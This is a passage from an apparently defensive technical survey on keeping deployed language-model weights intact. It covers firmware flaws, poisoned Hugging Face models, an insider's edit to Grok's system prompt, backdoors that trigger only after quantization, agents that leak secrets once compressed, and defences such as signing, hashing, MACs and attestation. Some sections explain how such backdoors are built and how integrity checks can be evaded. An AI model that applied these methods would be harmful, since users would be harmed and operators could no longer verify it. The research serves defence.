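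All these reports concern software that anyone can download and examine. The largest AI companies use much private serving code, and outsiders have much less chance to find its flaws. The published record is therefore better evidence about small providers and people who run their own models.

### Flaws in management controllers and network cards

A flaw in a management controller can be worse than one in a model server, because the controller runs independently of the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder from the controller, and security software on the host often can't inspect it.

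The most serious confirmed case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, server management software that AMI makes and several server manufacturers use. Eclypsium discovered the flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, and published the details in March 2025. An attacker who could reach the controller over a network could bypass the login and take full control of it, then install malicious software, tamper with firmware or damage the server. The vulnerable machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for eight NVIDIA GPUs.

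AMI released a fix that month, but each manufacturer had to add it to its own firmware, and operators then had to install the updated firmware. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium said it was the first management-controller flaw on that list. CISA did not name the victims or state the attackers' purpose, so the listing confirms that someone used the flaw to get into servers but not that anyone used it to change a model.

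In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, that allowed an attacker to bypass the login or gain greater privileges. Operators can reduce the danger by keeping management controllers on a separate network, which would block most attackers who don't already have access inside the data centre.

DPUs have had similar problems. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated a way around the start-up protection of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, used it to install a bootkit (malicious software that loads before the operating system), and then attacked the host's memory from the card. The talk makes the access in Eclypsium's later demonstration more plausible, but it is not independent evidence because both came from the same company.

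Rankiteo's *NVIDIA* (2026) describes another critical flaw in BlueField's networking software. NVIDIA discovered the flaw itself and patched it in July. It was mainly a concern for data centres where customers who don't trust each other share networking equipment. Nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

### Confirmed attacks and insider changes

Attackers have broken into AI systems many times, but usually to steal something or to use the computers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco list two cases from 2026 in which attackers compromised popular Python packages, LiteLLM in March and Lightning in April, to steal passwords and access keys. Malicious code running inside an AI program could in principle have edited the model's weights too.

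A longer campaign targeted Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray systems for about seven months, stealing credentials and using the victims' hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo warned that the same access would have allowed them to tamper with models. The attackers apparently found mining more attractive, which is useful evidence about their motives.

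In November 2026, the security company malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that users had downloaded them 2,428 times. Altered chat templates made two of the models begin every reply with a command that would install a program for controlling the user's computer remotely. The other three output instructions for coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed "What is".

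There were probably far fewer victims than downloads. The first two models account for 1,946 downloads, but their author added the triggering instruction only on 26 November, the day before malspark published its count, so most of those copies probably contained the malicious program without the instruction to run it. The files were already malicious when users downloaded them, so the attack took place before the models entered service.

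People inside a company may not need to break in to change how its model behaves. The clearest public case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

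xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, and outsiders had no way to check its account of the change. Users noticed the problem quickly because the replies were so far off topic. They would have had much more trouble detecting an instruction that affected only questions about South Africa.

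xAI had a similar incident earlier, in February 2025, which also left the model's weights unchanged. Users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval.

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said the incident had not affected its commercial models or online services. The sabotage happened during training rather than inference, but it shows that people who work on a model can be a threat to it.

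As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering the weights of a model in service. Eclypsium and Stealthium have done it in demonstrations, and intruders have had access that could make it possible. The lack of cases may partly be because most criminals want something they can sell straight away, such as stolen passwords or mined cryptocurrency. A changed answer is valuable mainly to someone who cares what a model's users believe, decide or build, as a government might.

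## Quantization experiments: when the compressed model behaves differently

A model's behaviour can also change without an intruder when its provider compresses it. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. On a grid with steps of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

Quantization rounds each weight, so many different original models can share one compressed version. Changes too small to alter the rounded values can add up, across billions of weights, to very different behaviour. Testing the original model therefore doesn't show how the compressed model will behave.

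### Models built to misbehave once compressed

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well but whose weights round to those of a harmful model when a user compresses it. A hash check would pass, because the downloaded file is exactly the one the attacker published.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described attacks of this kind before researchers tried them on large language models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, then altered several language models with up to 7 billion weights. Before compression, the altered version of StarCoder-3B, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests, compared with 70.5% for the untouched model. After 8-bit compression, the altered version did so in 2.8%. The tests covered four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attack targeted, so these figures don't describe the model's code in general.

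Other altered models refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests after compression, or mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their answers. They almost never did either at full precision. Their scores on general tests stayed close to those of the untouched models, so a public leaderboard would not have revealed the problem.

That study used simple formats that users can apply themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's popular "k-quant" methods adjust the grid for each small block of weights to reduce the rounding error. This makes it impractical to calculate exactly how far each weight can move, but the attack worked with an estimate.

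The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separately altered model for each format. The unaltered model wrote secure code in 71.5% of tests.

| GGUF format | Bits (approx.) | Secure code, original | Secure code, compressed | Brand mentions, original | Brand mentions, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 2 | 100.0% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 48.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 3 | 100.0% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 78.1% |
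| Q4_K_M | 4 | 99.9% | 20.0% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 99.7% | 17.9% | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| Q6_K | 6 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 0.7% | 80.5% |

A finer quantization grid limits each weight to smaller changes, but the attack still worked at six bits. The researchers also built one model to target nine GGUF formats at once. Its secure-code rate fell from 100% to between 11.3% and 44.4% after quantization, depending on the format.

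Attacks have since become stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) introduced a method called ACL. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared attacks on Qwen2.5-3B and found that the compressed model mentioned the chosen brand in 76.4% of its answers under ACL and 22.0% under the 2024 method.

*Widening the Gap* extends the attack to AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used methods that use sample text to decide how to compress the weights. Earlier attacks had worked poorly on such methods. The new attack adds a few very large weights, which can make the grid so coarse that nearby weights round to zero.

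### Agents that pass at full precision

The consequences are more serious when a model can act on a user's behalf. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) altered six models that call software tools, each with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Each model misbehaved only after it was compressed and only when its input contained a trigger. The attack never succeeded at full precision, but it succeeded in 76% to 100% of attempts after compression. That range counts only the compression format, out of three, in which the attack worked best for each model and task.

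In a simulated banking task, the compressed agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each secret tested, while the original agent did so in none of 100 attempts. In another demonstration, Liu and Yan served the same file in two ways, and the model misbehaved only when compressed.

Inspecting the weights did not help, because their statistics matched those of a clean model almost exactly. Restricting the agent's output to valid tool calls stopped one of the attacks but not another. Comparing the behaviour of the original and compressed models worked best, although a tester who had not found the trigger would probably miss the difference.

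The compression method also mattered. The attack still worked 87% of the time with AWQ in a small test, but GPTQ stopped it completely. This is weak evidence for GPTQ as a defence, because *Widening the Gap* describes a different attack that works against GPTQ.

### Defences against tampered originals

The simplest defence adds random noise to the weights before compression, which pushes some of them across rounding boundaries. In the 2024 study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the secure-code rate of a compressed Phi-2 model from 18.5% to 97.5% without harming its programming ability. A tenth as much noise raised the rate only to 32.6%, while ten times as much cut the model's programming score from 43.6% to 13.8%.

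The right amount also varies between models. In the GGUF study, 0.001 worked well for Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, which began to lose ability at 0.001. A provider that doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't easily tell whether it has added enough.

QVec, a defence from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moves each weight away from its rounded value before rounding it again:

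W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Here Q(W) is the rounded weight and α sets the size of the correction. With α at 0.3, a weight of 0.26 moves to 0.248, which rounds to 0.2 instead of 0.3. A weight of 0.29 moves to 0.287 and still rounds to 0.3. The correction therefore changes the rounding only for weights already near a boundary.

Seo and colleagues propose a different repair. They run the original and compressed versions of each part of the model on the same harmless inputs and find the main ways their outputs differ. They then add a small correction that restores the original's output in those respects. The table compares the smaller and full versions of this repair with other defences, including QuantGuard, which adjusts how each weight rounds.

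| Defence | Harmful requests answered after the ACL attack, Qwen2.5-3B | Average success of the *Widening the Gap* attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 68.2% |
| Random noise (0.001) | 0.2% | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The last column averages eight tests in which the attack worked when no defence was applied. Defences that nearly eliminated the older kind of attack barely affected the newer one, so a defence's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. Seo and colleagues did not test their repair against an attacker who had designed a model to evade it.

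Seo and colleagues' comparison may also be unfair to QVec, because they fixed α at 0.3 for every model, while Yang and colleagues choose it by checking each model's performance. In the comparison, QVec lowered the models' MMLU scores by 4.9 to 11.4 percentage points, whereas Yang and colleagues report that it preserves ability.

The smaller ReQOR correction increased average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes. The full correction increased it to 4.90, which cancels much of the memory saved by compression. ReQOR and QVec need the original weights, so someone who has only a compressed file can't use either.

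### What ordinary compression does to refusals

Compression can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format, as judged by another AI model.

| Format | Bits (approx.) | Models | Largest change, in percentage points |
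|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

Refusals changed little in the GGUF versions until compression went below four bits. They changed far more in the AWQ and GPTQ versions, which used four bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't reliably predict how much refusals will change.

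Ordinary quality checks missed many of these changes. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while the quality of the model's other answers held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5 points. A provider that tested safety only when quality fell would have approved this model.

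Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. On 400 jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

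Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, according to an AI judge. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effects. They moved the two models' results by only about one point or less on average. Reversing the actual rounding errors seemed to reverse the effect, and doubling them made it larger. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, which differ between compressed versions.

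The 8-bit results were more reassuring because no model's rate of harmful answers changed significantly. The 8-bit versions still worded most of their replies differently, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. A tester who saw one refusal turn into a harmful answer could easily mistake this variation for an effect of compression.

Quantization also affects how easily bit flips undo safety training. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran et al., 2025) found that common quantization formats made these attacks harder but did not prevent them.

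### Why the studies disagree

The two studies report different results for what appears to be the same model and method. Kadadekar found that GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 21 percentage points, while Kaya found that it lowered the model's rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 5 points. With AWQ, Kadadekar measured a 23-point drop in the refusal rate, while Kaya found no significant change.

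The studies may disagree partly because they used different prompts. Kadadekar mostly measured refusals of direct harmful requests, while Kaya's results here come from jailbreaks. The compressed models probably differed too. AWQ and GPTQ choose the compressed values using sample text, known as calibration data, so two people can apply the same method to the same model and get different rounding errors. Both studies found that Q4_K_M changed refusals little.

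The results also depend on how researchers judge answers. In one of Kadadekar's tests, counting refusals by their wording gave a refusal rate 65 percentage points away from the AI judge's. In Kaya's tests, the model's replies stopped after 128 tokens, and many ended just as the model was starting to comply, which helps explain why Kaya counted more harmful answers than the judge did.

Quantization can also reduce a model's refusals even when its accuracy holds up. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions better than the other models at four bits, but had the largest loss of refusals on a medical safety test, at 17.8%. Changing the calibration data did not solve the wider problem of uneven results across tests. In four of five models, it improved accuracy on one medical exam but reduced it on another,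 and so did further training.

There is less evidence about honesty, which is also harder to score. Kadadekar's two AI judges agreed on 91% of answers in a refusal test but only 74% in a truthfulness test. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tests compressed models on logic, common sense and popular misconceptions, using prompts that encourage either honest or deceptive answers. It reports that a different way of choosing tokens can make compressed models more truthful without further training.

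Providers can also compress the KV cache, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's refusals began to collapse at six bits, and that its behaviour flipped in 90.3% of cases at four bits. At four bits, Mistral-7B's behaviour flipped in 15.2% of cases, while Llama and Gemma models did not collapse until two bits. Qwen-2.5-72B also collapsed at two bits, so larger models were not always safe.

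### Testing the version that users will get

Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 that users test compressed models before relying on them, and later results give more reason to do so. The test has to use the same compressed weights, KV cache settings and serving software as the live system. Some servers compress a model as it loads, so there may be no separate compressed file to test.

The test also needs enough prompts. Suppose compression changes the outcome on a share c of n prompts and shifts the overall rate by s. The standard error of that shift is

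√((c − s²)/n)

In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama 3.2 3B, the outcome changed on about 17% of the 400 prompts, and the net change was about 10 points. This gives a standard error of 2 points, or a margin of error of roughly 4 points. With 100 prompts, the margin would be about 8 points, so the test could easily miss a 5-point drop in refusals. Testing an 8-bit version alongside the 4-bit one would help show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

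Repeating a full safety evaluation for every format takes a lot of work. Kadadekar proposes a less demanding first check that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. The check flagged all nine of the worrying combinations and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low risk. However, Kadadekar set its thresholds using the same 45 versions, so the check could perform worse on new ones.

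Even a large test can miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. The results also apply only to the version tested, and a provider might later switch to a different format to save money. Customers who see only the answers can't easily compare the two versions, although researchers have developed statistical tests for undisclosed compression.

### Checking who made the conversion

Many people download models that a third party has already compressed, particularly in GGUF format. That third party can add a backdoor that the original model didn't have. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that does this by choosing whether each weight rounds up or down. Rounding 0.26 to 0.2 instead of 0.3 increases the error only from 0.04 to 0.06, so the change can look like ordinary compression.

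Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMQuA*, demonstrated an attack on large language models that takes place during conversion. The altered models refused more than 90% of the harmless requests the attack targeted. In another test, models used to screen harmful content misclassified up to 68% of the examples they had previously classified correctly. The models' average ability barely changed, and many defences either failed to detect the attack reliably or required substantial resources. QVec does not cover this case, because it assumes the conversion software is sound.

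A provider can reduce the risk by converting the developer's original model itself, using software it trusts. If someone else converted the model, the provider can repeat the conversion and compare the files. This works only if the process always gives the same result and whoever converted it has published the software version, settings and any calibration data.

In the GGUF study's scenario, an honest third party correctly converts an attacker's tampered model and unknowingly spreads the harmful version. A signature on the converted file would identify who made it but would not show that it behaves like the original.

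It would be safer for developers to make, test and sign the compressed versions themselves. Customers would then know which versions the developer had evaluated, but would still need to know that the provider was using one of them and had not compressed it further.

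## Checking the weights: hashes, signatures and authentication codes

A provider can check that its copy of a model matches the developer's by comparing hashes. The case for this method is mostly deductive, and experiments mainly measure its overhead. With SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output, a random change to a file has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of leaving the hash the same. If the function has no exploitable flaw, the expected hash is genuine and the checking software is trustworthy, then matching hashes mean the files are almost certainly identical. An attacker will usually find it easier to break one of these assumptions than to find a different file with the same hash by brute force.

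### Signing a model

A large model comes as many files, including the weights, the settings and the chat template. A signed manifest lets a provider check them all together:

1. The developer computes the hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a secret key and publishes the signature with the model.
3. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature with the developer's public key.
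4. The server recomputes every file's hash and compares it with the manifest.
5. If any file is missing, altered or not on the list, the server refuses to load the model.

The manifest has to cover every file, because checking only the weights would miss an altered chat template or computation graph. It should also name the approved version, since an old model with known faults still has a valid signature.

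*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents an open format for such manifests. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked on the format through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

Users also need to know that the public key belongs to the developer. OpenSSF (2025) lists several options, from a company's own certificates to bare keys. A bare key shows only that whoever holds it signed the model. Another option is Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore records signatures in a public log, which lets developers notice signatures someone else has made in their name.

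Google (2025) recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a sharing site, chooses it for an application or uses it to train another model. It adds that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the system that trained the model.

### How widely developers use signing

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle as an adopter of the format, but it describes a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Signing at that stage would not reveal a change made on the author's computer before the upload.

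There seems to be no public count of how many models are signed or how often users check the signatures. A "Signed" label in a catalogue does not protect users who skip the check. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same service as the model. Someone who took over that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model, unless the user had saved the real certificate earlier.

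Many people also run a compressed copy that the developer's signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 of them contained model files. For 148 of those, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so someone could in principle repeat the conversion and compare the results. But none of the 198 fully recorded how the conversion software had been built, and only 19 named its version.

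The zero partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for this information. Even without a record, a tester can sometimes check a file by trying likely settings, as Liu and Tsai did for eight compressed files from four collections. They reproduced one file exactly using only the information on the models' pages. They reproduced seven once they also knew how many bits each part of the model used and how the processor rounded its arithmetic.

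The rounding matters because some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The tiny difference can change a block's scale factor and therefore the stored weights. A single setting in the conversion software removed this difference between the two kinds of processor tested. Perplexity was 0.06% higher with that setting, which could be chance.

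When Liu and Tsai recalculated the calibration data from the same text, the numbers came out slightly different, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (separate arrays of weights). Whoever converts a model therefore has to publish the calibration data as well as the text.

If a repeated conversion doesn't match exactly, the tester has to decide whether tampering caused the differences. Liu and Tsai found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of weights could go unnoticed among ordinary rounding differences. That is about 3 million weights in their 1.5-billion-weight test model, and some of the simulated attacks needed only a single bit flip. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit, so they recommend relying on exact matches.

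### What BadEngram's verifier caught

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights, and tested whether a signed manifest could be used to detect it. They altered six tensors in the part of the model that retrieves stored values from a large memory table. Their verifier accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and correctly identified the six tensors.

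The theory predicts this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works on a very large model. It also shows why the manifest must cover everything. The attack changed neither the memory table nor the main network, so a provider that checked only those would have accepted the altered model.

Fogel and colleagues say that their verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the developer signed it, including one built to misbehave only after compression. The verifier would also accept a malicious model if an attacker had stolen the signing key or broken into the system that builds the files. Like other load-time checks, it misses changes in memory after loading.

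### The cost of a hash

The time a check takes affects how often a provider is willing to run it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. The model occupied 8.6 gigabytes, so at the same rate a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes.

Ordinary hashing is slow partly because each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* instead uses a Merkle tree, which splits the data into blocks, hashes each block separately and then hashes the results in pairs until one is left. For four blocks B₁ to B₄, the final hash is

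h(h(h(B₁) ‖ h(B₂)) ‖ h(h(B₃) ‖ h(B₄)))

where h is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A change to any block changes the final hash, and a GPU can work on thousands of blocks at once.

On an RTX A6000, the fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. It needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler version needed room for a second copy of the model. The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage somewhat, because the CPU hashed the data in sequence and could also have used a tree.

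*Sentry* makes this check once, as the weights arrive in GPU memory.

### Repeating the check during service

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper from Intel Labs, proposes rehashing the model while it runs, every 30 seconds in one example. The paper argues that memory bandwidth ultimately limits how fast a GPU can hash a model.

That limit gives a minimum cost for any full check. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the GPU memory can supply 3.35 terabytes per second, reading every weight once takes at least

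140 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 0.042 seconds

One check every 30 seconds takes 0.14% of the server's time. Checking before every token would take far more. For most models, the server already reads all the weights to produce a token, so checking them each time would at least double the amount it reads.

Hashing the weights takes longer than just reading them. If the 26-second result in *Sentry* was the one that improved 269-fold, as seems likely, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, nearly nine times as long as it would need to read the weights. At the same ratio, the 140-gigabyte model would take about 0.36 seconds to hash, so a check every 30 seconds would use 1.2% of the server's time. This is a rough estimate from one small model on a workstation card, but it suggests that a provider could check the weights often with little slowdown.

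Checking the weights every 30 seconds would catch a lasting bit flip quickly, but the server might already have answered many users with the damaged model. An intruder who could write to memory and knew the schedule could also restore the original weights just before each check. Checking at random times would make this harder.

The provider also needs the right hash to compare with. If the server compresses the model as it loads, the weights in memory won't match the developer's files. The provider could take a new reference hash just after loading, but any error that had already occurred would become part of the reference. It would be safer to repeat the compression on a separate machine and compare the results.

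Small programming choices can also undermine a check. The Intel proposal aims to close the gap between checking a model and using it, but its sample code reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. Someone who replaced the file between the two reads would get past the check. To prevent this, the software has to load the same copy it hashed.

### Checking data as the chip reads it

A chip can avoid waiting for a scheduled check by verifying data every time it reads it from memory. An ordinary hash isn't enough if the attacker can write to that memory, because they can alter the data and replace the stored hash. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by using a secret key K:

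tag = MAC(K, data)

Only someone with the key can calculate the right tag for altered data. The calculation can also include the data's location and version number, so an attacker can't move genuine data to the wrong place or put back an old copy.

Larger blocks reduce the number of tags the chip has to read, but they also increase the delay, because the chip can't safely use any part of a block until it has read the whole block.

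*SILK* avoids most of the separate tags by storing checks in the weights themselves. In a 4-bit model, it adjusts some of the lowest bits in each group of 512 weights to encode a 36-bit check. Each check also depends on the data before it, and a full 128-bit tag follows every 32 groups. In the fastest setting, the chip starts calculating with a group once that group's check and the next group's check have passed, but it does not release the results until the full tag matches.

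Qi and colleagues calculate that, in this setting, an attacker has at most about a one in a billion chance of getting altered weights into the computation before the chip locks the key after 64 failures. The chance of getting a result out of the chip is about 1 in 2^122. Both figures assume that the underlying cipher behaves ideally and that the key stays secret.

Storing checks in the weights changes the model slightly. Always using the same bit positions raised the perplexity of TinyLlama, a small model, by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits reduced the rise to 0.45%, and adjusting other weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%. Across the 4-bit models tested, the average rise stayed below 0.4%.

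*SILK* also protects activations and the KV cache, which a hash of the weights does not cover. An 8-bit number has 256 possible codes, but many models use only those from −127 to 127. *SILK* uses the spare code, −128, as a second way to write zero, so each zero can store one bit of a check without changing its value. When there are too few zeros, it changes the lowest bits of other numbers. With 8-bit caches, accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

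The table shows how much time the checks added when the chip read data at different speeds, and compares them with a more conventional design that gives every 256 bytes its own short tag.

| Bytes read per clock cycle | Weights, *SILK* | Weights, conventional | Caches and activations, *SILK* | Caches and activations, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41% | 1.95% | 0.15% | 2.65% |
| 8 | 0.71% | 2.24% | 0.47% | 3.56% |
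| 16 | 1.07% | 2.74% | 1.01% | 5.14% |

These results come from simulations of a small chip design, and the weight tests used a model with only 0.5 billion weights. The last row also assumes a faster encryption circuit that the researchers have not yet shown to be practical. *SILK*'s circuits and memory took up an area equal to 25% of the accelerator's, although the share could be smaller on a large GPU. The design works well because language models read nearly all their data in order, but reading 512 bytes of weights from a random place took 5.3 times as long as with a conventional design.

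A chip built this way should catch most Rowhammer flips in the weights, as well as edits by an intruder who can write to the memory but doesn't have the key. It would not catch the faulty arithmetic that ByteDance found in its GPUs, because *SILK* checks the data going into a calculation but not the calculation itself. Providers also can't add this protection to GPUs they already own.

### Checking a sample of layers

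A device with little secure memory can check a few parts of a model at a time. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for phones and similar devices, intended mainly to let manufacturers prevent people from running unauthorized models on them. The manufacturer slightly adjusts each layer so that secret inputs produce a hidden mark in its output. While the model runs, software in an isolated part of the device regularly picks a few layers at random, gives them the secret inputs and looks for the marks.

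Suppose the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each check covers k. If altered layers always fail the test, the chance that one check misses all of them is

C(L − t, k) ÷ C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the researchers' example, the attacker has altered 4 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B and each check covers 4. The chance of a miss is 35,960 ÷ 58,905, or about 0.61. The device checks after every 100 tokens, so a 1,000-token conversation includes ten checks. The chance that all ten miss is

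0.61^10 ≈ 0.007

or about 1 in 140. This requires the device to choose the layers independently each time and the attacker to leave the change in place. An attacker who altered the model for only 100 tokens would face one check and escape 61% of the time.

A smaller change is also harder to find. If only one layer is different, each check has an 89% chance of missing it, and ten checks have a 31% chance of all missing it. The device would need 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens, to reduce that chance to 1%. Changes this small can matter, because editing one weight matrix in a single layer can be enough to change a fact the model has learned.

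The calculation also assumes that every altered layer loses its mark. A hash detects any changed bit, but the mark is in the layer's output, so a small edit might leave it intact. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a fairly large change, further training of Llama 3 8B. Every retrained layer failed the check, whether they retrained four layers or the whole model. After they retrained the whole model, about 85% of the hidden bits were still correct on average, but the system caught the layers because it treats a single wrong bit as a failure. They did not test it against single bit flips or small targeted edits.

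On a device with an Arm processor, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models. Running the whole model in the isolated area increased it by 473% and 626%, respectively. The marks raised perplexity by less than 1% on average. For a provider with a large GPU, repeated hashing seems to take less computation, and it would detect smaller changes.

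### If the host is compromised

An intruder who controls the host can replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. The table lists what must be trustworthy for each method to work.

| Method | What must be trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Signed manifest | The signer, the signing key and the computer that checks the files |
| *Sentry* | The computer running the check |
| Intel's repeated hashing | An Intel processor's isolated area and the GPU |
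| *SILK* | The AI chip, its secret keys and the software that prepares the weights |
| *AttestLLM* | The device's operating system and isolated area |

Moving the check to another computer gives only limited protection, because that computer still depends on what the host sends it. It could ask for a hash of the weights combined with a new random number each time, so that the host couldn't reuse an old answer. But an intruder could calculate that hash from a clean copy of the weights while answering users with the altered copy. A strict time limit might expose this if the clean copy were on a slow disk, but probably not if the intruder had a spare GPU.

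*AttestLLM* tries to prevent this kind of substitution by monitoring which parts of memory the running model uses. It gets this information from the operating system, so it isn't designed to stop an intruder who controls the operating system. The Intel proposal doesn't rely on the host's operating system, but according to its feature list, tamper-proof checking would require a later Intel technology that extends the isolated area to the GPU.

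*SILK* gives the host much less influence because the check runs inside the AI chip. An intruder on the host still couldn't create valid checks for altered weights without the key. But the host can change a prompt before the chip receives it, or an answer after the chip produces it. To protect those steps too, the provider needs to verify what software is running on the host, usually through hardware attestation.

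## Hardware attestation and confidential computing, and the attacks on them

A server's operator can make its software report anything, so a remote customer needs evidence that the operator can't fake. Attestation can supply this evidence, because the chip signs it with an internal secret key. Confidential computing combines attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect a program while it runs. CPUs have offered this for years, and in 2023 NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to offer it.

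### From a fused key to decrypted weights

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by watching an H100 start up. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can use such a system to protect a model's weights. Together they give the following chain:

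1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It also measures the firmware and certain settings, which means that it records their hashes.
3. A verifier (a program that checks the GPU) sends a new random number, to rule out an old report. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements.
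4. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it. It then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. It encrypts this key so that only the attested program can read it.

The fused key is hard to copy because NVIDIA destroys all other copies during manufacturing, according to its first white paper on the H100.

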